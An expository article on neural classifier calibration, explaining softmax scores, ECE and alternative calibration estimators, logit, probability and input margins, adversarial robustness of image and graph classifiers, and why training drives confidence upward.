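# Softmax confidence, calibration and adversarial margins in neural classifiers

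## Softmax scores, calibration and the three margins

A neural classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes, such as the kind of object in a photograph or the topic of a scientific paper. It also outputs a score for every class. The scores lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, so people naturally read them as probabilities, and 0.84 for "cat" looks like an 84% chance that the picture shows a cat. Many also take a high score to mean that a small change to the picture would not change the classifier's choice. These are different claims, and they are studied separately. Research on calibration compares the scores with how often the classifier is right, while research on adversarial robustness looks for the smallest change that makes the classifier switch to another class.

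### From logits to scores

The last layer of the network produces one number per class, of any size and either sign. This number is the logit, and the predicted class is the one with the largest logit. The softmax function turns the logits z into scores p. For class k,

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ),

where the sum runs over all the classes. Suppose there are three classes, with logits 4, 2 and 1. Their exponentials are 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, which add up to 64.7, and dividing each by the total gives scores of 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. The largest score, here 0.844, is the classifier's confidence. Only the differences between logits matter. Logits of 104, 102 and 101 would give exactly the same scores, because the common factor cancels.

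Any connection between a score such as 0.844 and a real frequency comes from training, not from this formula. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, write that the vector is "treated as a probability distribution" because the outputs have the right form. The usual training loss is the cross-entropy, also known as the negative log-likelihood (NLL), which is minus the logarithm of the true class's score, averaged over the training examples. In the example above, the loss is 0.17 if the first class is the true one, 2.17 if the second is, and 3.17 if the third is. Training changes the network's weights in small steps that lower the average loss. The slope of the loss with respect to the true class's logit is that class's score minus 1, and the slope for every other logit is that class's score. When the first class is true, a step therefore pushes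 the first logit up with a strength of 0.156 and the other two down with strengths of 0.114 and 0.042.

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) cites the standard result that the expected NLL reaches its minimum only when the scores equal the true probabilities of the classes given the input. This is a good reason to hope that the procedure yields accurate probabilities, but the result is about an average over the whole population of inputs. It doesn't guarantee that a network fitted to a finite training set will give accurate probabilities for new inputs.

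### Calibration is not accuracy

A classifier is calibrated when its confidence agrees with how often it is right. Guo and colleagues write the condition as

P(prediction correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1.

If a classifier is calibrated, 80 of every 100 predictions with confidence 0.8 should be correct. The classifier is overconfident at that level if only 70 are correct, and underconfident if 90 are. Few predictions in a real test set have exactly the same confidence, so the common summary measure, expected calibration error (ECE), groups predictions with similar confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups.

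The calibration condition applies only to groups of inputs. As Lane (2025) points out in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, a single prediction is either right or wrong, so it can match its own confidence only if that confidence is 0 or 1. *Adaptive Cumulative Mass Calibration with Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls calibration a marginal property because the equality need not hold at any particular input. For example, a classifier might assign confidence 0.8 to a group of inputs, always get the easy half right, and get only 60% of the other half right. It is perfectly calibrated at that confidence because it is right on 80% of the whole group, although its accuracy is not 80% on either half. Höltgen (2026) notes in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* that calibrated predictions let a user foresee how many of a set of events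 will occur, but not which ones.

The condition above, confidence calibration, concerns only the predicted class, and Lane calls it the most common form. Two stricter forms are class-wise calibration, which requires agreement for each class's scores separately, and full multiclass calibration, which requires it for the whole vector. For inputs with the scores of the running example, full calibration would require the second class to be the true one 11.4% of the time and the third 4.2% of the time, while confidence calibration is satisfied if the top class is right 84.4% of the time, however the errors divide. In what follows, "calibrated" means confidence-calibrated. The word has a different meaning in learning theory, where Awasthi, Mao and colleagues (2021), in *A Finer Calibration Analysis for Adversarial Robustness*, call a *loss* calibrated when bringing it close to its minimum also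 brings a second, harder-to-optimise loss close to its minimum.

A calibrated classifier can be useless. Suppose that 60% of inputs belong to the first class, 25% to the second and 15% to the third, and that a model ignores its input and always outputs 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15. It always predicts the first class with confidence 0.60 and is right 60% of the time, so it is perfectly calibrated, even in the strict multiclass sense. Ferrer and Ramos (2024), in *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities*, use this kind of model to argue that calibration is neither necessary nor sufficient for scores to be useful. *Non-Parametric Calibration for Classification* (2019) gives a two-class example, a classifier that always answers 0.5 on a balanced problem, and calls the missing quality sharpness.

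Cross-entropy does reflect the difference. The constant model has an average loss of 0.94. Another model might always give the scores 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042, but assign them to different classes for different inputs. If those scores matched the real frequencies, the model would be just as well calibrated and would have a loss of 0.52. Ferrer and Ramos recommend judging classifiers by proper scoring rules, which are losses, such as cross-entropy, whose expected value is lowest when the scores equal the reference probabilities. They would reserve calibration measures for diagnosis during development.

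Calibration can also change while accuracy stands still. Divide all three logits of the running example by 2 before applying the softmax. The scores become 0.629, 0.231 and 0.140, and the predicted class is the same as before. The divisor is the temperature T, and since it never alters the order of the logits it never alters a prediction. Whether the new confidence of 0.629 is better than the old one depends on the data. If inputs with these logits turn out to be correctly classified 63% of the time, T = 2 has repaired an overconfident score, but if the figure is 84% it has ruined a good one. (In practice, developers choose T on labelled data that they have held back from training.)

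### Three ways to measure a margin

Three different quantities measure how close a classifier's decision came to going the other way, and authors often call each of them "the margin".

The **logit margin** is the largest logit minus the second largest, and the **probability margin** is the largest softmax score minus the second largest. Both can be computed directly from the classifier's outputs with negligible extra computation.

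| | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Logits | 4, 2, 1 | 2, 1, 0.5 |
| Scores | 0.844, 0.114, 0.042 | 0.629, 0.231, 0.140 |
| Logit margin | 2 | 1 |
| Probability margin | 0.73 | 0.40 |
| Predicted class | first | first |

The logit margin and the probability margin determine each other only when there are two classes. For example, logits of 4, 2 and 2 have the same logit margin as 4, 2 and 1, but a confidence of only 0.787 and a probability margin of 0.68, because the third class takes a larger share of the probability. Some authors measure from the true class instead of the predicted one, and the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) defines the logit margin this way. The margin is then negative whenever the classifier is wrong. In the running example, the logit margin would be −2 if the second class were the true one.

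The **input margin** is the size of the smallest change to the input that changes the predicted class. It is the distance in input space from the input to the decision boundary, where two classes tie for the largest logit. *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) distinguishes this distance from the logit margin, which is measured in the output. Both margins are zero exactly on the boundary. Away from it, a large logit margin often goes with a large input margin, but the input can still be close to the boundary if the logits change quickly as the input changes. Calculating the input margin from the logit margin therefore requires knowing how fast the logits change.

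Unlike the other two margins, the input margin is hard to compute. *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues, 2024) notes that computing it exactly is generally intractable for deep networks. Researchers can instead find an upper bound by attacking the classifier. If an attack finds an input that changes the predicted class, the input margin is no larger than the distance to that input. A failed attack proves very little, since a better one might succeed, so establishing a lower bound requires a mathematical proof.

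A successful attack produces an adversarial example, an input with a small, deliberate change that makes the classifier get it wrong. The change can be too faint for a person to see. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, credits the term to Szegedy and colleagues, who showed in 2013 that image classifiers were easy to fool this way. It also lists earlier cases, from 2004, in spam filters.

Whether a change to an image counts as slight depends on how distance is measured. The l2 distance between two images is the Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of all squared pixel changes. The l-infinity distance is the largest change to any single pixel value. An l2 limit therefore restricts the combined size of the changes, which the attacker can concentrate in a few pixel values or spread over many. An l-infinity limit applies to each pixel value separately, so the attacker can change every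 one of them by up to the limit.

The l2 and l-infinity distances can differ greatly for the same change to an image. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour pictures, has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers, on a scale from 0 to 1. Ngnawé and colleagues test their classifiers at an l-infinity limit of 8/255, about 0.03. An attacker who changes every number by that amount moves the image an l2 distance of 1.74. Changing a single number from 0 to 1 moves it an l2 distance of only 1, but an l-infinity distance more than thirty times the limit. Interpreting an input margin therefore requires knowing which distance it uses.

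### Graphs, neighbours and edges

Some data come as a graph, a set of nodes connected by edges. In a citation network, the nodes are papers and the edges are citations. Each node has features, such as the words in the paper. In node classification, the class is known for a few nodes of one large graph, and the task is to predict it for the rest (Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann, 2018, *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*).

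A graph neural network (GNN) combines each node's features with those of its neighbours. The simplest form, mean aggregation, replaces a node's features with the average of its neighbours' features and passes the result to an ordinary classifier. The graph convolutional network that Zügner and colleagues attack takes a weighted average that includes the node itself and multiplies it by learned weights. It then repeats both steps once, so each prediction also depends on the neighbours' neighbours. The network ends with the usual softmax for every node, and its cross-entropy loss covers the nodes with known classes.

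Averaging over neighbours helps because connected nodes tend to share a class. This tendency is called homophily and is usually measured by h, the share of edges that join two nodes of the same class. Bahi (2026), in *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?*, calculates the effect for two classes with typical features +r and −r. For a node in the first class, a share h of the neighbours contributes +r and the remaining 1 − h contributes −r, so the average is (2h − 1)r. At h = 0.9 the average is 0.8r, which preserves most of the signal. At h = 0.5 it is zero, and below 0.5 it shifts the node towards the wrong class. The noise in the average shrinks as the number of neighbours grows. Bahi also notes that GNNs are often underconfident, whereas image classifiers are typically overconfident.

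An attacker can alter a node's features, like pixels in an image, but can also add or remove edges, for example by creating fake friendships in a social network. Edge changes are discrete, and the smallest is a single edge, so the l2 or l-infinity limit is replaced by an edge budget, the number of edges the attacker may add or remove. The attacker can also affect a target node without altering it directly, because changes around its neighbours can reach it through the averaging.

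In a GNN that only averages, a node's logits are the mean of its neighbours' contributions. If three neighbours contribute (5, 1, 1) and one contributes (1, 5, 1), the node's logits are (4, 2, 1), which give the same confidence of 0.844 as in the running example. An attacker who can only add or remove neighbours of these two kinds can reduce the first kind's lead by one with each change, so two changes produce a tie and a third flips the prediction. A node with 40 neighbours in the same proportions, 30 of the first kind and 10 of the second, has the same logits, the same confidence and the same two output margins, but flipping its prediction takes 21 changes.

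### Whether confident decisions are hard to overturn

Papers commonly assume that they are, often in passing. *Margin and Consistency Supervision for Calibrated and Robust Vision Models* (2026) introduces the logit margin by saying that larger values suggest "more confident and robust predictions". In *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale*, Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues (2021) base a theorem about attacks on the assumption that the number of edge changes a node can withstand depends only on its probability margin and grows with it. They call this a simplification, note that the number of neighbours also matters in a real attack, and give a second version in which the relation holds only on average. The nodes with four and 40 neighbours show why the first version cannot be literally true.

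The definition of calibration does not fix the input margin either. The constant model above is perfectly calibrated at a confidence of 0.60, yet no change to the input can alter its prediction. Changing the temperature shows the same problem in an ordinary network. Raising T from 1 to 2 lowers the confidence from 0.844 to 0.629 and may turn a badly calibrated classifier into a well calibrated one, but it leaves the decision boundary and every input margin unchanged. A score of 0.844 therefore does not correspond to any fixed distance from the boundary. Within one trained network, inputs with higher scores could still tend to lie further from the boundary, or networks with better calibrated scores could tend to be harder to attack. Finding out whether they do requires mathematical analysis of particular networks and experiments with attacks.

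## Measuring how far scores are from accuracy

Measuring calibration starts with labelled data that was not used in training. Guo and colleagues sort a classifier's predictions on this data by confidence into equal-width bins between 0 and 1. They then compute the average confidence and the fraction of correct predictions in each bin.

### The reliability diagram and ECE

A reliability diagram plots the accuracy of each bin against its confidence. The points of a calibrated classifier lie on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal show overconfidence, and points above it show underconfidence. Suppose a test set has 100 predictions, which fall into three bins:

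| Confidence | Predictions | Correct | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 50 | 43 | 0.86 | +0.09 | 0.045 |
| 0.75 | 30 | 21 | 0.70 | +0.05 | 0.015 |
| 0.55 | 20 | 12 | 0.60 | −0.05 | 0.010 |

The diagram would show two points below the diagonal and one above it, but not that half of all predictions are in the first bin. ECE takes the sizes of the bins into account. With n predictions in total and n_b in bin b,

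ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|.

Here the average gap, weighted by bin size, is 0.5 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.07. The maximum calibration error is the largest gap in any bin, which is 0.09. Guo and colleagues suggest it for high-risk applications, where the worst case matters more than the average. But it ignores bin sizes, so a bin with only a few predictions can determine it by chance.

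Because ECE uses absolute values, it does not show the direction of the errors. The last bin is underconfident, yet it adds to the total just as an overconfident bin would. Over all 100 predictions, the average confidence is 0.81 and the accuracy is 0.76, a difference of only 0.05 because gaps in opposite directions partly cancel. *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) reports the two directions separately. In this example, the overconfident part is 0.06 and the underconfident part is 0.01, which add up to the ECE of 0.07.

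### Why a calibrated classifier scores above zero

ECE is estimated from a limited sample, and the estimate tends to be too high when the classifier is well calibrated. For example, a bin might hold 100 predictions with confidence 0.8 from a perfectly calibrated classifier. On average 80 are correct, but the number varies between samples with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.8 × 0.2) = 4. The measured accuracy therefore has a standard deviation of 0.04, and its average distance from 0.8 is about 0.04 × √(2/π) = 0.032. ECE uses absolute differences, so overestimates and underestimates don't cancel. If every bin were like this one, the ECE would average 0.032 even though the true calibration error is zero. Reducing that average to 0.0032 would take 100 times as much data.

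In the three-bin example, the same calculation shows that a perfectly calibrated classifier with 50, 30 and 20 predictions at those confidences would have an average ECE of about 0.05, so the measured 0.07 is weak evidence of miscalibration. Only the first bin stands out, because if its true accuracy were 0.95, the chance of getting 43 or fewer of the 50 predictions right would be about 1%.

Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, measured the bias under realistic conditions. They fitted smooth curves to the outputs of ten trained image classifiers, which gave them simulated classifiers whose real calibration error they could calculate. They then drew artificial test sets and compared the estimates with the known answer. The bias was worst for perfectly calibrated models. In another simulation, reliably detecting an error of 2 percentage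 points took more than 10,000 examples, and with fewer than 500 the error had to exceed 10 points. (They used a version of the measure that squares the gaps, averages them and takes the root.)

The choice of error estimate can also change which recalibration method looks best. Roelofs and colleagues compared three recalibration methods on each of the ten classifiers. The method that looked best under the standard estimate was also best under their closest reconstruction of the true error for only three classifiers.

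### How the bins change the answer

ECE uses bins to estimate the average, over all inputs, of the gap between a classifier's confidence and its real accuracy at exactly that confidence. Many papers also call this average ECE, but "true calibration error" avoids confusion.

Wide bins can hide part of the calibration error. Merging the second and third bins of the example gives 50 predictions with average confidence 0.67 and accuracy 0.66. The two gaps of 0.05 had opposite signs and now almost cancel, so the ECE falls from 0.07 to 0.05 although no prediction has changed. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, prove that with unlimited data, binning can only lower the measured error. They also show that for any fixed set of bins, there is a case in which the binned error is zero but the true root-mean-square calibration error is at least 0.49. In each bin, the model's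 confidence is far too high for half of the inputs and far too low for the other half.

Narrow bins cause the opposite problem, because each holds few predictions and its accuracy is noisy. In the extreme case, each bin holds a single prediction, so its accuracy is either 0 or 1. If the 100 confidences in the example differed just enough to fall into separate bins, the ECE would be 0.31. Roelofs and colleagues found that the number of bins with the least bias grows with the sample size, so no single number suits every test set, though 15 is customary.

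Image classifiers often give most of their predictions a confidence close to 1, so bins of equal width put nearly everything into the top bin and leave the others almost empty. Bins of equal mass, which each hold the same number of predictions, had consistently lower bias in the simulations. Roelofs and colleagues also propose choosing the number of bins automatically, by adding bins as long as accuracy keeps rising from each bin to the next. This relies on the assumption that accuracy rises with confidence. This approach selected the right recalibration method for seven of the ten classifiers.

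### Debiased, kernel and rank estimators

If the gaps are squared, the sampling bias has a simple formula. When a bin holds n predictions and its real accuracy is q, the measured accuracy has variance q(1 − q)/n, and the squared gap is too large by that amount on average. The debiased estimator, which Kumar and colleagues took from meteorology, subtracts an estimate of this bias, a(1 − a)/(n − 1), where a is the measured accuracy.

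In the three-bin example, the weighted average of the squared gaps is 0.0053, and the weighted average of the corrections is 0.0059. Subtracting gives −0.0006, which amounts to an estimate of zero because a real error can't be negative. The first bin still looks overconfident after its correction, but the noise in the two smaller bins outweighs its contribution. Kumar and colleagues prove that the number of examples needed grows with the square root of the number of bins for the debiased estimator, but with the number of bins for the uncorrected one.

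ECE uses absolute gaps, which have no equally simple correction. Kumar and colleagues propose a simulation instead. They draw a new accuracy for every bin from a normal distribution centred on the measured one, recompute the ECE many times, and subtract the average increase from the original figure. *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers* (2022) replaces the repeated draws with an integral, which is faster.

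Kernel estimators measure calibration without bins. To estimate the accuracy at confidence 0.8, they average the outcomes of all predictions, giving the most weight to those with confidence closest to 0.8. The user must still choose how quickly the weights fall off, which involves the same trade-off as choosing a bin width. Smooth ECE makes this choice automatically. In tests by Roelofs and colleagues, a kernel estimator had the lowest bias of the estimators tested for perfectly calibrated models, but by far the highest for realistic ones.

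Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, avoid choosing a width. They sort the predictions by score, subtract each score from its outcome (1 or 0), multiply each difference by the next one in the list, and average the products to get an estimate called rankECE. Suppose two neighbouring predictions both have a score of 0.8 and the real frequency is 0.7. Each difference averages −0.1. Since the two outcomes are independent, the product of the differences averages 0.01, which is the squared gap between the score and the real frequency. Squaring a single difference would give 0.22 on average, most of it noise. The expected value of rankECE never exceeds the true squared error, and the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/n if the real frequency does not vary too sharply as the score changes.

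Some such assumption is unavoidable. Suppose a model gives a continuous range of scores close to 0.5. Every outcome might be a fair coin toss, or the score might determine the outcome completely, with outcomes switching between 0 and 1 over intervals of score too small for the sample to reveal. The data would look the same either way, but the true squared error is about 0 in the first case and 0.25 in the second. Any estimate must therefore be off by at least about 0.125 in one of the two cases. Chatterjee and Barber give a theorem with the same bound, which does not shrink as the sample grows.

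### The top class, each class and the whole vector

The discussion so far covers only the score of the predicted class, but the other scores can matter just as much. Kumar and colleagues imagine a diagnostic system that gives a 50% chance of a benign tumour, 10% of an aggressive cancer and 40% of some other condition. If the real frequencies among such patients were 50%, 40% and 10%, testing only the top class would not reveal the errors in the other two scores.

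A test of class-wise calibration, which looks at each class's scores separately, would catch this error. Yet even passing that test does not guarantee that the whole vector of scores is right. Suppose a classifier outputs only three different vectors, equally often:

| Scores | Real frequencies |
|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 0.3, 0.1, 0.6 |
| 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 | 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 |
| 0.3, 0.2, 0.5 | 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 |

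The third class always has the top score. When its score is 0.6, it is correct 60% of the time. When its score is 0.5, it is correct 60% of the time in one row and 40% in the other, which averages to 50%. The top class is therefore perfectly calibrated. The first class is calibrated too, since a score of 0.2 goes with frequencies of 0.3 and 0.1, and so is the second, for the same reason. But the full vector of scores is wrong in all three rows and would mislead a user every time, and no test of one score at a time would reveal the error.

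Using bins to test the calibration of the whole score vector quickly becomes impractical. With ten classes, there are 92,378 vectors whose scores are all multiples of 0.1 and add up to 1, and most would have no test examples. This is one reason most papers report only the calibration of the top class.

### Proper scoring rules and their two parts

Proper scoring rules don't use bins. Apart from the NLL, the best known is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the scores and the outcomes, where the true class counts as 1 and every other class as 0. Both are computed for each prediction and then averaged, so they don't have the bias described above.

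Proper scoring rules measure more than calibration. Berta and colleagues cite a 2009 result by Jochen Bröcker that splits the expected value of any such rule into two parts. The first, the calibration part, is the penalty for the difference between the scores and the real frequencies among inputs with those scores. The second depends on how well the scores separate the cases, and is larger when inputs with the same scores have more mixed outcomes.

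The three-bin example can be split this way if the two outcomes are "correct" and "wrong" and the confidence is the score for "correct". The Brier score is 0.1765. Its calibration part, the weighted average of the squared gaps, is 0.0053, or 3% of the total. Its separation part, the weighted average of a(1 − a), where a is the accuracy in a bin, is 0.1712. The NLL is 0.553, of which 0.032 is calibration and 0.520 is separation (the parts don't add up exactly because of rounding).

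A lower NLL does not always mean better calibration, because better separation can outweigh worse calibration. The constant model of the previous section is perfectly calibrated and has an NLL of 0.94. Another classifier always gives 0.90 to its chosen class and 0.05 to each of the others, and is right 84% of the time. It is overconfident by 0.06 but has a lower NLL, 0.57.

Proper scoring rules can also rank two sets of confidences differently. In the three-bin example, replacing every confidence with the overall accuracy of 0.76 would worsen the Brier score from 0.177 to 0.182 but slightly improve the NLL, from 0.553 to 0.551. The NLL improves because it penalizes the seven mistakes made at confidence 0.95 more heavily than the Brier score does.

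The NLL does isolate calibration when comparing the same classifier at different temperatures. Changing the temperature is a reversible transformation of the scores, so it leaves the separation part unchanged, and any change in the expected NLL comes from the calibration part. But the calibration part depends on the whole score vector, so the ECE of the top class could still move in the opposite direction.

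Berta and colleagues use the same idea to estimate calibration error without bins. They train a second model to correct the classifier's scores, then measure how much the correction lowers the loss on held-out data. Only the best possible correction would remove the calibration part of the loss entirely, so on average the method gives a lower bound. For absolute gaps, they designed a loss that only requires the second model to predict whether each score is too high or too low.

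One study tested 17 estimators on two-class problems, using labels redrawn from a fitted model so that the true error was known. Most estimators that fit and measure on the same data overestimated the absolute error in 69% to 98% of cases, while the held-out versions did so in 13% to 34%. The study's default estimator typically recovered 84% of the true error. Ordinary ECE with equal-mass bins was statistically tied with it, so the simpler method is still usable for two classes. For whole vectors, the new method was clearly the most accurate, and the only earlier estimator tested, a kernel method, overestimated in 99% of cases. The classifiers used tabular data, and results for image networks could differ.

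### Distance from calibration

Even with unlimited data, a tiny change in scores can cause a large change in the true calibration error. *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with two equally common inputs, one with outcome 0 and the other with outcome 1. A model that scores both at 0.5 is perfectly calibrated. If the scores change to 0.499 for the first and 0.501 for the second, the error jumps from 0 to 0.499, because every input scored 0.499 has outcome 0 and every input scored 0.501 has outcome 1. Binned ECE is no more reliable here, because it depends on the number of bins. An even number of equal-width bins puts a boundary between the two scores and gives an error of almost 0.5, while an odd number puts both scores in the middle bin and gives 0.

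Błasiok and colleagues propose measuring how far the scores would have to move to become perfectly calibrated. For a model f, the distance from calibration is the smallest average value of |f(x) − g(x)| over all perfectly calibrated models g. In the example, this distance is at most 0.001. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) notes that changing the scores by some average amount changes the distance by at most that amount.

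A drawback of the distance is that it depends on the inputs, so two problems with identical scores and outcomes can have different distances. Błasiok and colleagues prove that a measure using only scores and outcomes can at best determine the distance up to a square, so a reading of 0.01 might mean a distance of 0.01 or about 0.1.

The smooth calibration error is one measure that does this. It gives every score a weight between −1 and 1, chosen to maximise the average of weight × (outcome − score). Without further limits on the weights, this maximum would be the true calibration error. The smooth version also requires the weights of any two scores to differ by no more than the scores do. The scores 0.499 and 0.501 must then have almost the same weight, so their errors cancel.

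Błasiok and colleagues recommend that people who want to keep using binned ECE add the bin width to it. Apart from sampling noise, the sum is an upper bound on the distance from calibration, but a loose one, since 15 equal-width bins add 0.067 to the ECE. *Computational and Statistical Hardness of Calibration Distance* (2026) proves that computing the distance exactly is NP-hard in general, so no efficient algorithm exists unless P = NP. The paper gives an efficient approximation for when the full distribution is known, but it also shows that the number of examples needed to estimate the distance grows with the number of possible inputs.

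### Metrics that can be estimated and acted on

A small distance from calibration does not make the scores safe to use. In *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025) say a calibration metric should be testable, meaning that a finite sample is enough to estimate it reliably, and actionable, meaning that a small value guarantees that people who rely on the scores make good decisions.

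Their counterexample can be illustrated with an airline that cancels flights when the forecast chance of a storm is at least 75%. Storms come on 75% of days. A model forecasts 74% on every day that has a storm and 76% on every day that doesn't. These forecasts are within 0.01 of a constant 75%, which would be perfectly calibrated, so the distance from calibration is at most 0.01. Yet the airline flies into every storm and cancels on every clear day. The true calibration error is 0.385, which does reveal the problem. Rossellini and colleagues prove that when this error is small, no reinterpretation of the scores could improve such yes-or-no decisions by much. But it can't be estimated from any sample without further assumptions.

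Their compromise is the Cutoff Calibration Error. Each interval of scores has a value, which is the average of outcome minus score over all predictions, with predictions outside the interval counted as zero. The error is the largest absolute value for any interval. In the three-bin example it is 0.06, from an interval that covers the two overconfident bins, and in the storm example it is 0.195. The metric is testable, but the proven bound on the estimation error is about 0.22 with 10,000 examples, so the guarantee is more useful in theory than for a typical test set. It is also actionable, but only in comparison with monotone reinterpretations of the scores, which preserve or reverse their order. The authors defend this limit as common sense, since nobody takes an umbrella only when the forecast chance of rain is between 20% and 50%.

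In *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret*, Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues (2026) object that the limit leaves other kinds of miscalibration undetected. They first prove that no metric can fully have both properties if people treat each score as an exact probability. Their argument resembles the one about the two worlds. When all the scores in a sample are different, someone looking back can always find a perfect response to each one.

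One solution is for decision-makers to round each score to a coarse grid before using it. Many predictions then share the same rounded value, so the real frequency of the outcome at that value can be measured. The new metric, Soft-Binned Calibration Decision Loss, chooses the grid so that its spacing roughly balances the measured error. The loss from trusting the rounded scores is at most four times the metric, whatever the decision. The metric's estimation error falls roughly as 1/√n, up to a logarithmic factor, while that of a comparable binned ECE falls as 1/n^(1/3). These rates leave out constants, so they don't show which metric is better for a test set of a given size. In simulations where the best reinterpretation of the scores was not monotone, the new metric still tracked the losses, while the Cutoff Calibration Error did not.

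These results apply to binary outcomes. They also apply to a multiclass classifier if the outcome is whether its top class is correct, but then the guarantees cover only decisions based on its confidence.

### When annotators disagree about the label

All of these metrics compare a prediction with a correct label, but people sometimes disagree about which label is correct. Dermatologists can differ on whether a lesion is malignant, and a blurry picture might show a cat or a dog. Datasets usually keep only the majority vote. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (Tao, Luo and colleagues, March 2026) shows how this can make an overconfident classifier look calibrated. If 70% of annotators choose one class and 30% another, the vote always picks the first. A classifier that predicts that class with confidence 0.98 is right every time by the vote, but a randomly chosen annotator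 would agree with it only 70% of the time.

The paper therefore reports ECE in two ways, once against the voted label and once against labels drawn at random from the annotators' answers, averaged over 100 draws. In an artificial dataset with two clear clusters and one ambiguous cluster, fitting a temperature to the voted labels lowered the voted-label ECE from 3.25% to 1.11% but raised the ECE against the annotators' answers from 6.26% to 9.64%. The fitted temperature was 0.62, which raised the confidence of a model that was already overconfident about the ambiguous cluster. More flexible corrections did not help, because they were also fitted to the voted labels instead of the annotators' answers.

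Tao and colleagues then tested four benchmarks, two with real annotators' answers and two medical ones with simulated disagreement. Fitting the correction to the full spread of answers made the ECE against annotators 55% to 87% lower than ordinary temperature scaling did. A version that used a single randomly chosen answer per example did as well, so developers may not need to collect many answers for each input.

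The annotators' answers are the right reference if the score is meant to estimate how often another expert would agree. If a biopsy later settles the diagnosis, the relevant frequency is how often the biopsy confirms the prediction, which can differ from both the annotators' vote and the spread of their opinions.

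## Why training makes scores too high or too low

The cross-entropy loss depends on the size of the logits as well as their order. Once a network classifies a training example correctly, training can lower the loss further by scaling up all the logits, which raises the confidence without changing the decision. In the running example, doubling the logits to 8, 4 and 2 raises the confidence from 0.844 to 0.980. The loss falls from 0.17 to 0.02 if the first class is correct, but rises from 2.17 to 4.02 if the second is.

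### Confidence follows accuracy on the training set

The mistakes that remain in the training set limit how far the logits grow. Suppose there are two classes, every training example has the same logit margin, and the classifier is right on a share a of the examples. With confidence c, the average training loss is

−a ln c − (1 − a) ln(1 − c),

which is lowest at c = a, so the best confidence equals the training accuracy. At 100% accuracy no logit margin is large enough, because a larger one always gives a lower loss. With the test accuracy in place of a, the same formula gives the NLL on new data. For a classifier that is right on 90% of new inputs, the results are:

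| Training accuracy | Best logit margin | Confidence | Overconfidence on new data | NLL on new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.2 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 99% | 4.6 | 0.99 | 0.09 | 0.47 |
| 99.9% | 6.9 | 0.999 | 0.099 | 0.69 |

(If the margins differ between examples, a weighted version holds. At the best scale, the gaps between confidence and correctness, each multiplied by the example's margin, add up to zero.)

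Real networks behave much like this. In *The Calibration Generalization Gap*, Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues (2022) trained several kinds of image classifier to tell cars from trucks in a large set of synthetic pictures. The networks had an ECE close to zero on their training images, even while they still made many mistakes on them. ECE could be much higher on new images, but it increased less from training to test images than the error rate did.

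Carrell and colleagues trained one network repeatedly on the same 10,000 images. Before about the thousandth batch, its ECE was below 0.05 on both the training and test sets, although its test error was above 20%. By batch 4,032 it made almost no training errors, and its test ECE had risen close to its test error. The test ECE could not go much higher, because a classifier with confidence 1 on every input has an ECE equal to its error rate. Another network, trained on new images in every pass, kept a low test ECE throughout. Carrell and colleagues present both regularities as observations with exceptions, and their bound limits the size of the calibration error but not its direction.

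### Growing weights and the maximum-margin separator

In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) study linear classifiers trained on two classes that a flat boundary can separate perfectly. The classifier multiplies the input by a vector of weights, and the size of the result is the logit margin. They prove that gradient descent, which lowers the loss step by step, keeps lengthening the weight vector after the last training mistake disappears. The length grows without limit, in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps. The vector's direction approaches that of the maximum-margin separator, the boundary that lies as far as possible from the closest training examples.

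The direction settles there because the loss flattens exponentially as the margin grows. For a correctly classified example with a large logit margin m, the slope of the loss is roughly e^(−m), so an example with margin 10 changes the weights about 7 times as much as one with margin 12. After the weights double, the margins are 20 and 24, and the ratio is about 55. Eventually nearly all of each update comes from the examples closest to the boundary, and each step moves the boundary away from them.

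In one illustration, the closest examples of one class are the points (0.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 0.5), and those of the other class are their mirror images through the origin. The best boundary is 1.41 away from all four. Late in training, every tenfold increase in the number of steps adds about 2.3 to the logit margin at these points and cuts the gap between their confidence and 1 to about a tenth. Their confidence can keep approaching 1, but the distance from the boundary to the closest example can never exceed 1.41.

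The boundary improves very slowly. The training loss falls in proportion to 1/t after t steps, but the direction of the weights approaches its limit only as 1/ln t. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical account of deep learning, describes late training as a stage in which the weights mostly grow in length and rotate slowly towards the maximum-margin direction. Soudry and colleagues prove a similar result for several classes with the softmax. *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Nacson, Lee and colleagues, 2018) extends the two-class result to networks of any depth whose layers are all linear, and shows that it fails for losses that level off too slowly. For ordinary deep networks, the 2017 proof covers only special cases, such as training a single layer. The result also depends on the training method. In an experiment with Adam, which adapts the step size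 for each weight, the weights did not approach the maximum-margin direction.

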